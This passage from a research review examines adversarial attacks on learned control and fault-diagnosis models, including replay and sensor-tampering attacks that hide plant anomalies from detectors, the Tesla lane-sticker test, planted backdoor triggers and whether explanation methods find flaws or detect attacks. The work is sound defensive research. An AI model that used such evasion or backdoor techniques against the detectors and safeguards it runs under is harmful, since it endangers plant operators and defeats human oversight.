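Even when an attack makes a model give a wrong output, other safeguards may prevent damage. A routine inspection may find the worn bearing that a diagnostic model missed, and an interlock, a separate device that blocks unsafe actions, may stop a harmful valve movement. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* includes one such safeguard, a set of rule checkers whose workings the attacker does not know. Many other experiments measure only the model's error, so their success rates are not estimates of how often an attack would cause an accident.

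The experiments therefore made very different demands on the attacker:

| Target | What the attacker could change | What the attacker knew | When the changes happened | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | Every reading | The model's parameters, or a copy trained on its outputs | On stored data | Wrong diagnoses |
| Anomaly detectors for water systems | All of the sensors or only some | The whole detector, or only recordings of the process | Live, within milliseconds | Missed anomalies |
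| Simulated cars and drones | Everything the controller received | 20 recordings and a simulator | Throughout each run | Broken safety limits |
| Fan in a fibre factory | The machine itself | Common faults and maintenance mistakes | During scheduled stops | Wrong diagnoses |

### How realistic are the published attacks?

In a dissertation, Sánchez Collado reviewed 34 studies of attacks on learned models in smart grids, published between 2019 and 2024. Ten considered only a white-box attacker, eight only a black-box attacker and six only an attacker with partial knowledge, while the other ten compared several levels of access. Twenty studies included white-box access, which Sánchez Collado treats as an extreme case, often involving an insider. Four studies used substitute models to make their attacks more realistic, but assumed that the attacker had data similar to the target's training data.

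The studies were also difficult to check. Only six of the 34 (about 18%) supplied source code, compared with 39% in an earlier review of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Sánchez Collado tried to run all six, but only one worked as supplied, and it came from Sánchez Collado's own earlier research. The others had problems such as missing files, incompatible software versions or a failed data download. The published results may still be right, but few people outside the original teams can have confirmed them.

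Experiments can also differ from real attacks because many models receive features that software computes from raw signals, such as an hourly average or the strength of a vibration at one frequency. A researcher can change these features directly, but a real attacker has to find a raw signal that produces the changed values. There may be no such signal that is physically plausible and also follows the network's communication rules. Sánchez Collado therefore argues that researchers should test attacks on real signals and network messages.

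### Why attack the model at all?

Anyone able to rewrite sensor data could arguably harm the plant more simply than by exploiting a learned model. In 2000, an attacker in Maroochy Shire, Australia, remotely manipulated sewage valves and released more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage, according to Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks*. The Stuxnet malware changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent false readings to hide what it was doing. Neither attack depended on a weakness in a learned model. False readings can also mislead an ordinary PID controller.

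The objection seems right for an intruder who can command the equipment, and a plant with poor network security should fix that before worrying about adversarial inputs. The objection is weaker when the attacker has more limited access.

An intruder may control only a few sensors. Erba and colleagues tested a replay attack, which hides a disturbance by sending old, normal readings in place of current ones. If the attacker could replace fewer than 95% of the readings, the replay raised more alarms than leaving the disturbance unhidden, because the old values disagreed with the genuine ones. Attacks designed around the relations the detector had learned between sensors needed far less access. In data from a water-distribution system with 82 sensors, altering four reduced the share of anomalies the detector caught from 68% to 12%.

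This shows that someone with partial access can exploit a model's weakness, but only for concealment. The attack hides a disturbance that something else has already caused, so the intruder still needs a way to do the damage. The detector also missed about a third of the anomalies before anyone attacked it.

Partial access, such as the ability to alter readings but not send commands, could also cause damage directly. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that an attacker could train a model on a plant's data and use it to generate fake readings that make the plant adjust itself harmfully. But if nothing checks the readings, a crude false value might mislead a conventional controller just as well. A learned controller adds a distinct risk mainly when a change small enough to pass the checks can still produce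 a large wrong action.

The sceptic's premise also fails if the attacker can change the scene without touching any data. This matters most for cars, drones and robots in public places, where strangers can put things in front of a camera. This objection is weaker inside a plant, because many sensors sit within pipes and vessels, and a person who can reach a machine with a spanner can usually damage it without attacking the diagnostic model. A vandal on a road also has cruder options, such as blocking a lane.

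Finally, an attacker may want the harm to look like an ordinary error. Diagnostic models already make mistakes, so a few more might prompt a maintenance request instead of a criminal investigation. This advantage shrinks as the attack gets bigger. Repeated errors that favour the same outcome form a pattern, a serious accident attracts investigators, and a break-in may leave traces in the network's logs. Disguising the attack as an error is also no use to an extortionist, who needs the victim to know about it.

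These replies describe a patient attacker with a specific reason to stay hidden, which probably excludes most criminals. CSET similarly says that using machine learning to model an industrial process should reduce failed attacks by advanced groups but do little for less skilled ones.

### Demonstrations on real products

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is the best-known test on a commercial product that steers a vehicle. The researchers placed stickers on the road, and the driver-assistance system misread the lane markings and steered the car into the oncoming lane. In another test, an altered image made the car turn on its windscreen wipers. They also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but that was a conventional hack of the car's computer and did not rely on a model's error.

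An attacker could use the stickers without network access but would need inside knowledge to prepare the attack. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the research relied on root privilege, meaning full control of the Autopilot computer. An attacker might get this by buying and dismantling the same model of car, but it would be much harder to buy a copy of a particular refinery's controller.

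Tesla replied that the lane test was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. It said the researchers had shown the wiper image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had seemingly patched the flaws, but the 2017 and 2018 fixes Tesla described in its reply were for the gamepad attack. Tesla relied on the driver to deal with the lane-marking attack, and a controller that runs without supervision has no one to override it.

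Most of the cases examined in ATLAS are also tests by researchers. ATLAS labels each case as an "exercise" or an "incident", and only three of the 16 cases numbered 7 to 22 are incidents. The exercises include successful attacks on an email filter, a commercial face-identification service and one of Kaspersky's own malware detectors. They show that commercial products can have these weaknesses, but they don't show that criminals exploit them.

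### The record of hostile use

None of the three incidents in that part of ATLAS involved plant control or fault diagnosis. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce abuse. Starting in 2020, a man wearing wigs deceived the identity-checking company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million through false unemployment claims. In 2022, someone planted a malicious package among the components of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

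Sánchez Collado searched another collection, the AI Incident Database, and listed the six entries most closely related to energy, the latest from October 2024. One concerns a smoke alarm that users could silence by accident, and another concerns fraudsters who imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive. None of the six involves an adversarial input to a control or diagnostic model. The dissertation also cites a case in which attackers used AI rather than targeting it. OpenAI reported that a group suspected of links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used the company's language models to research PLCs.

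National agencies treat the threat as credible. CISA warns in its guidance that attackers could manipulate AI data and models to cause incorrect outcomes or bypass safety measures, but its table of risks gives no real example.

These sources therefore contain no confirmed hostile attack on a deployed control or diagnostic model, but they are incomplete. ATLAS has other cases, and the energy list stops in 2024.

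Finding no such case, even in a complete record of public incidents, would be weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, using invented rates, that investigators recognise one attack in five and that one in four of those becomes public. Each attack then has a 5% chance of entering the record. After ten attacks, the chance that the record is still empty is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and it falls below 5% only after about 59 attacks. An empty record is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against occasional ones.

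Investigators could well recognize only a small share of attacks on these models. The ID.me fraud involved at least 180 claims and left a trail of payments, whereas a single wrong valve movement might leave only an odd reading and an equipment fault. To identify an attack, investigators would have to suspect the model, still have the exact inputs it received, and be able to tell a deliberate change from sensor drift. A less worrying reason for the lack of cases is that attackers have had easier ways to cause damage and few learned controllers to target, though learned controllers are already becoming more common.

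## Can explanations reveal a flaw before deployment?

A plant's owner can learn little from past incidents about where a model is weak, so it would help to find the weakness before installing the model. The hope is that an engineer will study explanations of the model's outputs, see that it relies on something it should not, and repair it before anyone exploits the flaw. For example, an engineer might notice that a bearing classifier recognises wear by a faint hum that came from the test bench, not the bearing.

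Finding a flaw before deployment is harder than explaining a failure that has already happened, because the engineer does not know where to look or whether a flaw exists. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, observe that researchers often justify explanation methods by the need to understand models in unfamiliar situations, but that these methods have uncovered previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases.

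### Dividing an alarm between two readings

Suppose a model computes an alarm score from a temperature and a flow rate. An engineer can measure what each reading contributes by replacing it with its typical value and running the model again. The score is 0.1 with both readings replaced, 0.5 with only the real temperature, 0.2 with only the real flow rate, and 0.9 with both real readings.

Restoring the temperature adds 0.4 before the real flow is restored and 0.7 after. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.55. Restoring the flow adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to the total rise of 0.8.

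For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs other than i, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(C) is the model's score when it is given only those inputs. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

Averaging over orders can hide a difference that matters to an attacker. A second alarm that scored 0.1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.9 in the same four cases would also have Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.25, so an engineer comparing the two explanations would see no difference. But if both alarms sound when their scores exceed 0.6, an intruder who resets the flow reading to its typical value silences only the original alarm. Its score falls to 0.5, while the second alarm's falls to 0.65.

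Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. With 52 sensors there are about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ sets, and a computer that evaluated a million a second would need more than 140 years to explain one output. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate the values instead. Their method can divide a controller's choice of action, the reward it later collects, or a prediction of that reward among the inputs. They prove that an ideally trained network would give exact values for every state the controller visits, but the proof does not cover other states, where an attacker might try to send it.

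### Gradient maps and decisive moments

A gradient map takes much less computation. It shows the gradient, the same list of rates an attacker uses to choose a harmful change. It is limited as an explanation because it describes the model only near a single input. If a temperature is so high that the alarm score has levelled off near its maximum, raising it slightly barely changes the score, so the map assigns almost no importance to the temperature even though it caused the alarm.

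Integrated gradients reduce this problem. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a normal reading, to the reading being explained. Each input's share is its average gradient multiplied by its change from the baseline, so the result depends on which baseline is chosen.

In *ABIGX*, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) give an example from the Tennessee Eastman plant in which one raw material stops arriving. A gradient map of their neural network gave no weight to the control signal for that material's flow, although that signal was one of the two variables at the root of the fault. The gradient for the signal was much larger closer to normal operation than at the faulty reading.

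They also identify a problem specific to fault classifiers. A classifier has to tell faults apart as well as detect them, so it puts weight on variables unrelated to the fault in question. In their simplified linear model, each fault disturbs one variable of its own. With 14 faults, a gradient map assigns the 13 irrelevant variables a combined 93% as much importance as the true cause. Integrated gradients cut this to about 15% if the fault shifts its variable by five standard deviations.

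An engineer may care more about when a controller made a decisive choice than about which sensor influenced one action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes several methods that identify such moments. EDGE, a 2021 method by Guo, Wu, Khan and Xing, fits a statistical model to recorded runs and estimates how much each moment contributed to the final reward. StateMask, from 2023, trains a second network to replace the controller's actions with random ones wherever this lowers the reward only slightly. The moments where it leaves the controller's action in place are the decisive ones.

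### A counterfactual is a close relative of an attack

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the output to be different. For example, an operator might learn that the controller would not have adjusted a valve if the level had been half a point higher. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and notes that counterfactuals are under-represented in work on learned policies.

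Fault-diagnosis engineers have used the idea for decades and call it fault reconstruction. Suppose two meters on the same pipe read 10 and 14 litres per second. The readings should match, so a detector computes a score equal to half the squared difference and sounds an alarm if the score exceeds 2. Here the score is 8, so the alarm sounds. Lowering the higher reading by 4 brings the score to zero, which suggests that this meter reads 4 litres per second too high. Raising the lower reading by 4 also brings the score to zero, so the engineer needs other evidence to decide which meter is wrong.

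An intruder who wanted to hide the disagreement would do almost the same calculation, but could stop as soon as the score fell to 2, so a change of 2 would be enough. Zhuo and colleagues prove more generally that, for fault detectors, the usual form of fault reconstruction and an attack that may alter only one variable solve the same optimisation problem.

Their framework, ABIGX, uses this. It runs a standard gradient attack to move a faulty set of readings towards normal, changing many variables together instead of one at a time. It then applies integrated gradients along the path between the altered readings and the real ones. The researchers prove that, for simple linear detectors, two long-established diagnostic methods are special cases of ABIGX.

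Counterfactuals and adversarial inputs differ in plausibility and purpose. A useful counterfactual describes a state the plant could really be in, and the engineer wants it to point to a physical cause. An adversarial input has to escape notice but need not correspond to any real state, and the attacker wants the output to change without any change in the plant. This difference suggests how explanations could expose a flaw. If the smallest change that clears a genuine alarm is a set of tiny shifts across 40 sensors, with no physical meaning, the search for an explanation has produced an adversarial input.

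The results on Tennessee Eastman data show how hard such explanations are to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the variables at the root of a fault above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five methods scored between 0.33 and 0.48 on an autoencoder that detected faults, all below chance, and between 0.40 and 0.61 on a neural network that classified them. ABIGX scored 0.38 on the autoencoder and 0.56 on the classifier, slightly below plain gradient maps on both.

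By another measure, ABIGX did best on both models. The researchers restored the faulty values one at a time, starting with the variables each method ranked highest, and the model's output moved towards "fault" fastest with ABIGX. Its explanations therefore described both models well, but they identified the cause of the fault less accurately than guessing for the detector and only slightly more accurately than guessing for the classifier.

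This may be harmless, because in a closed loop a fault in one place soon disturbs variables elsewhere, and a detector can reasonably respond to those. But the model might also depend on a variable that it should ignore. An explanation looks the same in either case, so an engineer who finds an unexpected variable at the top of the list would need to investigate before concluding that the model is flawed. The method worked far better on maps of defective silicon wafers, where the cause was a visible pattern in the picture. ABIGX scored 0.84 on these maps, compared with 0.57 for gradient maps.

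### What engineers have improved with explanations

Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, used explanations to simplify a fault detector for the Tennessee Eastman plant. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the network's output score back one layer at a time, dividing it according to how much each connection contributed, until each input has a share. They averaged these shares over many samples, removed the least relevant inputs, retrained the network and repeated the process.

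| Stage | Inputs to the network | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All current readings | 52 | 91.55% |
| After one round of removal | 30 | 93% |
| After two rounds | 24 | 93.23% |
| The 24 readings plus two earlier values of each | 72 | 93.5% |
| After further removal | 50 | 96.43% |

Removing inputs raised accuracy by 1.7 points, adding the earlier values raised it by 0.3, and removing more inputs raised it by another 2.9. The team also redesigned the network's layers at each stage, so some of the gain may have come from that. A similar procedure raised the accuracy of naming the fault from 81.9% to 88.4%.

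These gains may be overstated. According to the paper's list of steps, the team computed the relevances on the test data, but the paper's formulas refer to training data. If the team did use the test data to choose the inputs, the final scores don't measure performance on unseen data. The team also left out three of the 20 faults because earlier studies had found them nearly impossible to detect.

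The explanations did reveal that the detector performed better without 28 of its measurements, an ordinary model fault that nobody had specified in advance. Agarwal and colleagues were looking for higher accuracy, not a security flaw, and they did not attack either the original detector or the smaller one.

A smaller detector might be more robust. In the simple linear detector with independent sensors, cutting the inputs from 52 to 24 reduces the worst-case shift, relative to the score's normal variation, by about a third. But a network with fewer inputs may depend more on each one, so altering a single reading could mislead it more easily. Determining which version is more robust would require attacking both.

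Cheng and colleagues describe how Guo and colleagues used EDGE to repair a game-playing agent. They took games the agent had lost, used explanations to find the decisive moments, and tried a fixed number of random actions at each. If an action turned the loss into a win, they stored the situation and the action in a table. When the agent later encountered a stored situation, it took the stored action. Otherwise it played as before.

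They also studied a simulated contest in which one player tries to get past another. An adversary had learned to win by pretending to fall over, which disrupted its opponent's play. By comparing lost and won games, the researchers identified the moments when seeing this behavior contributed to the opponent's losses. When they hid the adversary from the opponent at those moments, the opponent's win rate rose significantly.

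In both cases the agent had already lost, so the failure was known before the explanation began. The explanation usefully located the cause, but an engineer with no record of failures would have had no input for the method. The survey's third author, Xing, also worked on EDGE, so its account is not independent.

The table would be a poor repair for a plant. Cheng and colleagues note that its success depends heavily on the number of random trials and the size of the table. A set of 50 continuous sensor readings almost never repeats exactly, so a plant would need a rule for deciding when two situations are similar enough to treat as the same. KataGo's developers faced a comparable problem when new opponents found variations on the losing positions they had taught the Go program. Trying random actions is also unsafe in a real plant, so the trials would have to run in a simulator.

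Later work repaired agents by resuming their training from the decisive moments. This could make an agent too specialised in those moments, so RICE, a 2024 method, mixed them with ordinary starting points. SHINE, another 2024 method, looks for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger. It collects runs in an environment where the trigger occurs, uses explanations to isolate the features common to the affected moments, and retrains the agent to ignore those features. It may work without prior knowledge of what the trigger looks like, but it requires recordings in which the trigger was present.

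### Can people find a flaw they have not been told about?

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal an unknown flaw by building one into a model and withholding it from the people who examine the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a misleading cue in the training data. For instance, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray from one age group, so the model learned to estimate age from the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The team counted a model as defective only if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the wrong class.

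The researchers tested four attribution methods, a method that measures how far a model depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on an output. When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the attribution methods usually highlighted it in models that relied on it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the highlighted area and the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same methods also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so highlighting the tag was weak evidence of a flaw. The methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

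The team then examined ordinary images without the tag, as an engineer who had never thought of the tag might. They compared the explanations from defective and sound models, and concluded that the attribution methods did not reveal the defect. However, for three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the explanations did differ. But an engineer usually has no sound copy to compare the model with, and two separately trained models may also produce different maps for harmless reasons.

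Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, defective model | Warning, sound model | Warning, defective model |
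|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. Unwarned groups shown attribution maps or concept scores rated it one point below the sound model, so the explanations seem to have made them more doubtful. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and the model would still have gone into use.

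*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect cues that the user does not know about, and argues, more hopefully, that some types may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical difference between the explanations of sound and defective models shows that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but a person looking at one model may not notice it.

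Casper and colleagues set a different test, using backdoors. They planted 12 in an image classifier by altering or relabelling a small fraction of its training images. Four were triggered by a small picture, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style spread across the whole image, such as wood grain, and four by an everyday object, such as a fork. The classifier was meant to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The picture and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the object triggers on 31% to 43%. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

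The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the small-picture triggers, an advantage no engineer would have. They measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image and uses no information about the model.

They then tried nine methods that need no examples of the trigger. These synthesis methods search for an image, or a patch to add to one, that pushes the model strongly towards a chosen output. The team asked 1,000 people to use the results to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did clearly better than guessing, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time. Showing all nine sets of results together gave the highest score, although the advantage over the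 best single method could have been chance. No method worked for triggers based on visual style.

A real search would be harder for several reasons. The participants chose from eight options, one of which was correct. The researchers also applied the methods to the output they knew the backdoor affected, whereas an engineer would have to check each output. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to leave a strong association in the model, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

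Both tests used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. Flaws could be harder to spot in plant data. Anyone can recognise a fork in a synthesised picture, but a pattern across 1,664 sensor values doesn't resemble anything familiar. But an engineer who knows the rotation frequencies of a bearing has clear expectations of what a diagnosis should depend on, and could notice when a model depends on something else.

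Since then, researchers have mostly worked on better and faster explanations of learned policies. The 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues describes how researchers evaluate these explanations. They ask people whether they understand the agent better, remove the supposedly important inputs or moments to see whether performance drops, or check whether retraining based on the explanation helps. The survey doesn't list a blind search for a hidden flaw, so a method could do well on all of these measures without having been shown to reveal an unknown weakness.

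### Looking inside the network

The methods described so far mostly relate a model's inputs to its outputs, but researchers can also study the network's internal parts. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used sparse autoencoders to examine how a language model approximates a standard reinforcement-learning method. They list such tools as a promising direction for developers who need to locate design flaws.

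In principle, internal study could reveal a mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate. The evidence from Casper and colleagues is discouraging, though it concerns an older technique. Images synthesised to activate individual internal neurons helped people less than images synthesised directly for the affected output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many neurons, and that studying those neurons one by one brings in unrelated, distracting features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such patterns, so they might do better. They would also have to work on the small control networks used in plants, which differ greatly from language models.

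### The flaw may be where nobody looked

An attribution describes the model at an input someone chose to examine. If the model behaves well there and badly elsewhere, even an accurate attribution will not reveal the flaw. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that no method that relies on a dataset can identify failures absent from the data.

Suppose a learned controller reacts much too sharply to readings in a narrow band, and one in every thousand readings during normal operation falls in that band. An engineer who examines 200 randomly chosen explanations has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one from the band. Even that explanation might show that the level sensor accounted for most of the valve's movement, which is what the engineer would expect.

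Averaging over more explanations adds only more inputs of the same kind. Agarwal and colleagues averaged relevance over samples that the network had classified correctly, which suits their purpose but leaves out its errors. Cheng and colleagues note a similar limit for methods such as EDGE, whose accuracy depends heavily on the recorded runs. Such methods therefore reveal little about states outside those runs, which an attacker could also exploit.

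A flaw can be spread across every input without standing out at any of them. In the linear detector with 52 sensors, each weight has a size of 0.05. A sensor one standard deviation from its average therefore changes the score by 0.05, and no sensor looks more suspicious than another. The detector is weak because all 52 effects can push the score in the same direction. The model should be using each of these inputs, so the engineer has nothing to remove. Attribution is much better suited to finding a misleading cue such as the hospital tag.

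The engineer also needs to be able to trust the explanation, which someone who controls the model or its inputs may be able to manipulate. The next section discusses this problem.

### Explanations as a guide to searching

A defender of explanation methods can reply that engineers should use explanations to decide where to attack their own model, rather than wait for a flaw to show up in a picture. This is a good reply because the information in an explanation often helps a search for attacks more than it helps a person reading the explanation.

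Gradient maps are the simplest example. A map of the linear detector shows 52 bars of equal length. Adding up their lengths and multiplying by the perturbation budget of 0.1 gives 0.26, the exact worst-case shift. For a neural network, the same calculation gives only an estimate, but a computer can repeat it for thousands of recorded readings. It can then pick the readings where the estimated shift is largest relative to the distance to the alarm threshold, and run stronger attacks from those.

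For controllers, the best evidence comes from attacks guided by explanations. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to find the most important moments in games that an agent had won, then forced bad actions at those moments. According to Cheng and colleagues, later work with StateMask substantially reduced an agent's reward by interfering in only 10% of time steps. More accurate explanations also led to more damaging attacks. An engineer could use the same methods in a simulator to find when a controller has the least room for error.

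Casper and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their most successful methods all grew out of research on adversarial attacks. One of these, which the team developed, searches natural images for those that affect the network most like a synthesised attack, then tests which ones mislead it. The result is a combination of real objects that a person can name, which is easier to act on than a strange synthetic texture. A comparable method for a plant might search years of records for real sensor patterns that resemble an attack. It could test combinations that have not yet occurred, but only of patterns already in the records.

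However, when explanations guide a search, much of the success in finding failures may come from the search itself. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor that found a simulated body's falls thousands of times faster than random testing, without explaining them. To show that explanations add something, researchers would have to run an explanation-guided search and an ordinary directed search for the same computing time and compare how many distinct failures each finds. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

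Explanations may be more useful after a search has found failures. An engineer can learn from a single failing input that the model can fail, but not how far the problem extends. If an explanation correctly identifies what the failing inputs have in common, the engineer can look for other cases, decide whether a real plant could produce them, and test whether retraining has fixed the cause or only the known examples. KataGo's developers might have learned sooner from such a test that their program still misjudged rings of stones.

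## Can explanations expose an attack in progress?

Explanations might reveal an attack on a model even if nobody found the flaw it exploits before the model went into service. An altered input can look normal but still make the model use its inputs in an unusual way. A second model, called an attack detector here, can learn the usual pattern of attributions and raise an alarm when an input produces a different one.

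### Watching the pattern instead of the readings

For the linear detector with 52 sensors, an attack is no easier to spot in the attributions than in the readings. Each sensor's attribution is its weight multiplied by the reading's distance from average, so the attributions are just the readings on another scale. If an attack shifts a reading by a tenth of its standard deviation, the attribution also shifts by a tenth of its own standard deviation.

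Any benefit must come from the model's non-linearity. In a neural network, each input's influence depends on the values of the others, and an attack pushes the inputs towards a region where the network responds differently. The attributions may then change far more than the readings.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested whether explanations can expose attacks on classifiers of photographs and handwritten digits. They drew on Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features and reasoned that if an attack changes mainly those features, the network's decision should rest on an odd mixture of evidence. They estimated Shapley values for the network's last internal layer instead of for the pixels. For the photographs, that layer had 64 neurons and there were ten classes, so each image had a pattern of 640 values. When an attack made the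 network classify a car as a cat, the pattern combined parts of the usual car pattern with parts of the usual cat pattern.

The team then trained a small neural network to distinguish the patterns of normal images from those of images altered by various attacks. It scored a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one about 97% of the time, for both photographs and digits. The figure stayed about the same when they tested the network on a type of attack missing from its training. But they defined a type as one attack method combined with one way of measuring the size of the change, so the training data could still include close variants of the missing attack. Detection rates also varied by attack, from 12.6% to 100% with most above 90%, according to a later summary by Hickling and colleagues, who adapted the idea to drones.

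### A simulated drone

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied attribution patterns to a learned controller for a simulated drone. The drone had to fly about 20 metres to a goal, avoiding obstacles on the way. The controller received depth images, which record the distance to whatever is in front of the drone, and the distance and direction of the goal. It set the drone's forward speed and rate of turn.

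The attack altered the depth images by repeatedly applying the one-step gradient formula, using the controller's parameters. An attack on a single decision could change the drone's rate of turn by about 60 degrees a second at 1.5 metres from an obstacle, but by only about 25 at 3 metres. At 1 metre it had no effect, possibly because the obstacle filled the image and left no edges to exploit. The drone usually recovered from a single wrong turn, so the team attacked five decisions in a row, starting at a random moment.

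The attack cut the drone's course completion rate from 80% to 35%, a fall of 45 percentage points. Both figures come from flights with an additional hand-written rule for avoiding obstacles switched off. The fall from 97% to 35% reported in the paper's summary exaggerates the damage because the 97% came from unattacked flights with the rule on. The study doesn't show how well the drone would have coped with the attack if the rule had stayed on.

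The researchers compared three attack detectors, all based on SHAP estimates for the rate of turn:

| Attack detector | What it reads | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Attributions of the depth-image pixels | 56% | 13 seconds |
| Convolutional network | Attributions of the pixels in five depth images | 80% | 13 seconds |
| Recurrent network | Attributions of 48 internal values over ten time steps | 91% | 0.02 seconds |

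Guessing would score 50%. The convolutional network was too slow to be useful, because calculating an attribution for every pixel took so long that it could make only about one check per flight. The recurrent network needed far fewer attributions and took less time than the controller's own decision, about 0.05 seconds, so it could check every step. The paper's summary gives the recurrent network's score as 91%, while the conclusion gives 90%.

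Hickling and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of attack, in simulation, and never attacked the detectors themselves. They also didn't test a detector that read the 48 internal values without computing attributions. The sequence of those values alone might have been enough to detect the attacks, so the explanations may have contributed less than the study suggests.

The detectors may also have been more useful than their accuracy suggests. Only about 61% of attacks on a single decision changed the drone's turn by a large amount, and the researchers suspect that the convolutional network missed attacks that had little effect. Because missing a harmless attack matters little, counting only attacks that changed the drone's course would have measured protection better.

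### Newer tests

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, avoided the need for examples of attacks. They worked with a classifier that labels network traffic from connected devices as harmless or malicious. An intruder might alter malicious traffic so that the classifier lets it through. The team trained an autoencoder on the attributions of unaltered traffic, and it raised an alarm when it rebuilt a new set of attributions badly. They compared it with a detector of the same design that used adversarial training:

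| Errors per 10,000 cases | Detector using attributions | Detector using adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unaltered traffic | 45 | 265 |
| Missed one-step attacks | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed PGD attacks | 0 | 790 |
| Missed DeepFool attacks | 96 | 3,351 |

The attacks greatly changed the attributions. For example, the time between packets rose from 33rd to second in importance under the one-step attack. But the published attributions for that attack and for DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, so one set may be a copying error.

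According to the paper's formulas, the "unaltered" examples behind the false-alarm figure were malicious traffic that nobody had disguised. Most traffic on a real network is harmless, and the detector might flag that traffic more or less often.

AmI, a 2018 method for detecting attacks on face-recognition networks, shows how much a detector's results can depend on how researchers test it. AmI finds neurons linked to features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses, then strengthens their activity and weakens that of the other neurons. If this changes the network's answer, AmI treats the image as an attack. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, called the method "completely ineffective", even against attackers who had not taken it into account.

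*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) traced much of the disagreement to one setting that controls how strongly AmI boosts the chosen neurons. With the default value, AmI caught 19% of one type of attack, although its developers had reported 97%. Ma and Ye could reproduce the published results only by choosing a different value for almost every type of attack, which an operator can't do for an attack that hasn't happened yet. In small tests, the results also changed with the operating system and the software that ran the network, so a plant would have to repeat its tests after an ordinary software upgrade.

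The original tests of AmI used only attacked images, so they could not reveal false alarms. In Ma and Ye's tests, with one value of the setting, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the face-recognition network. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that hadn't fooled the network, or 92%. Ma and Ye class these images as benign, although they were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs. Because AmI flagged nearly every image, its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can tell successful attacks from other images.

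### Why most alarms would be false

A detector in a plant may check tens of thousands of decisions a day, and hardly any of them will involve an attack. Even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a detector catches 91% of attacked decisions and correctly clears 91% of normal ones, which Hickling and colleagues do not claim. On equal numbers of attacked and normal decisions, a detector could also reach 91% accuracy by catching every attack but raising a false alarm on 18% of normal decisions, or by catching 82% of attacks and never raising a false alarm.

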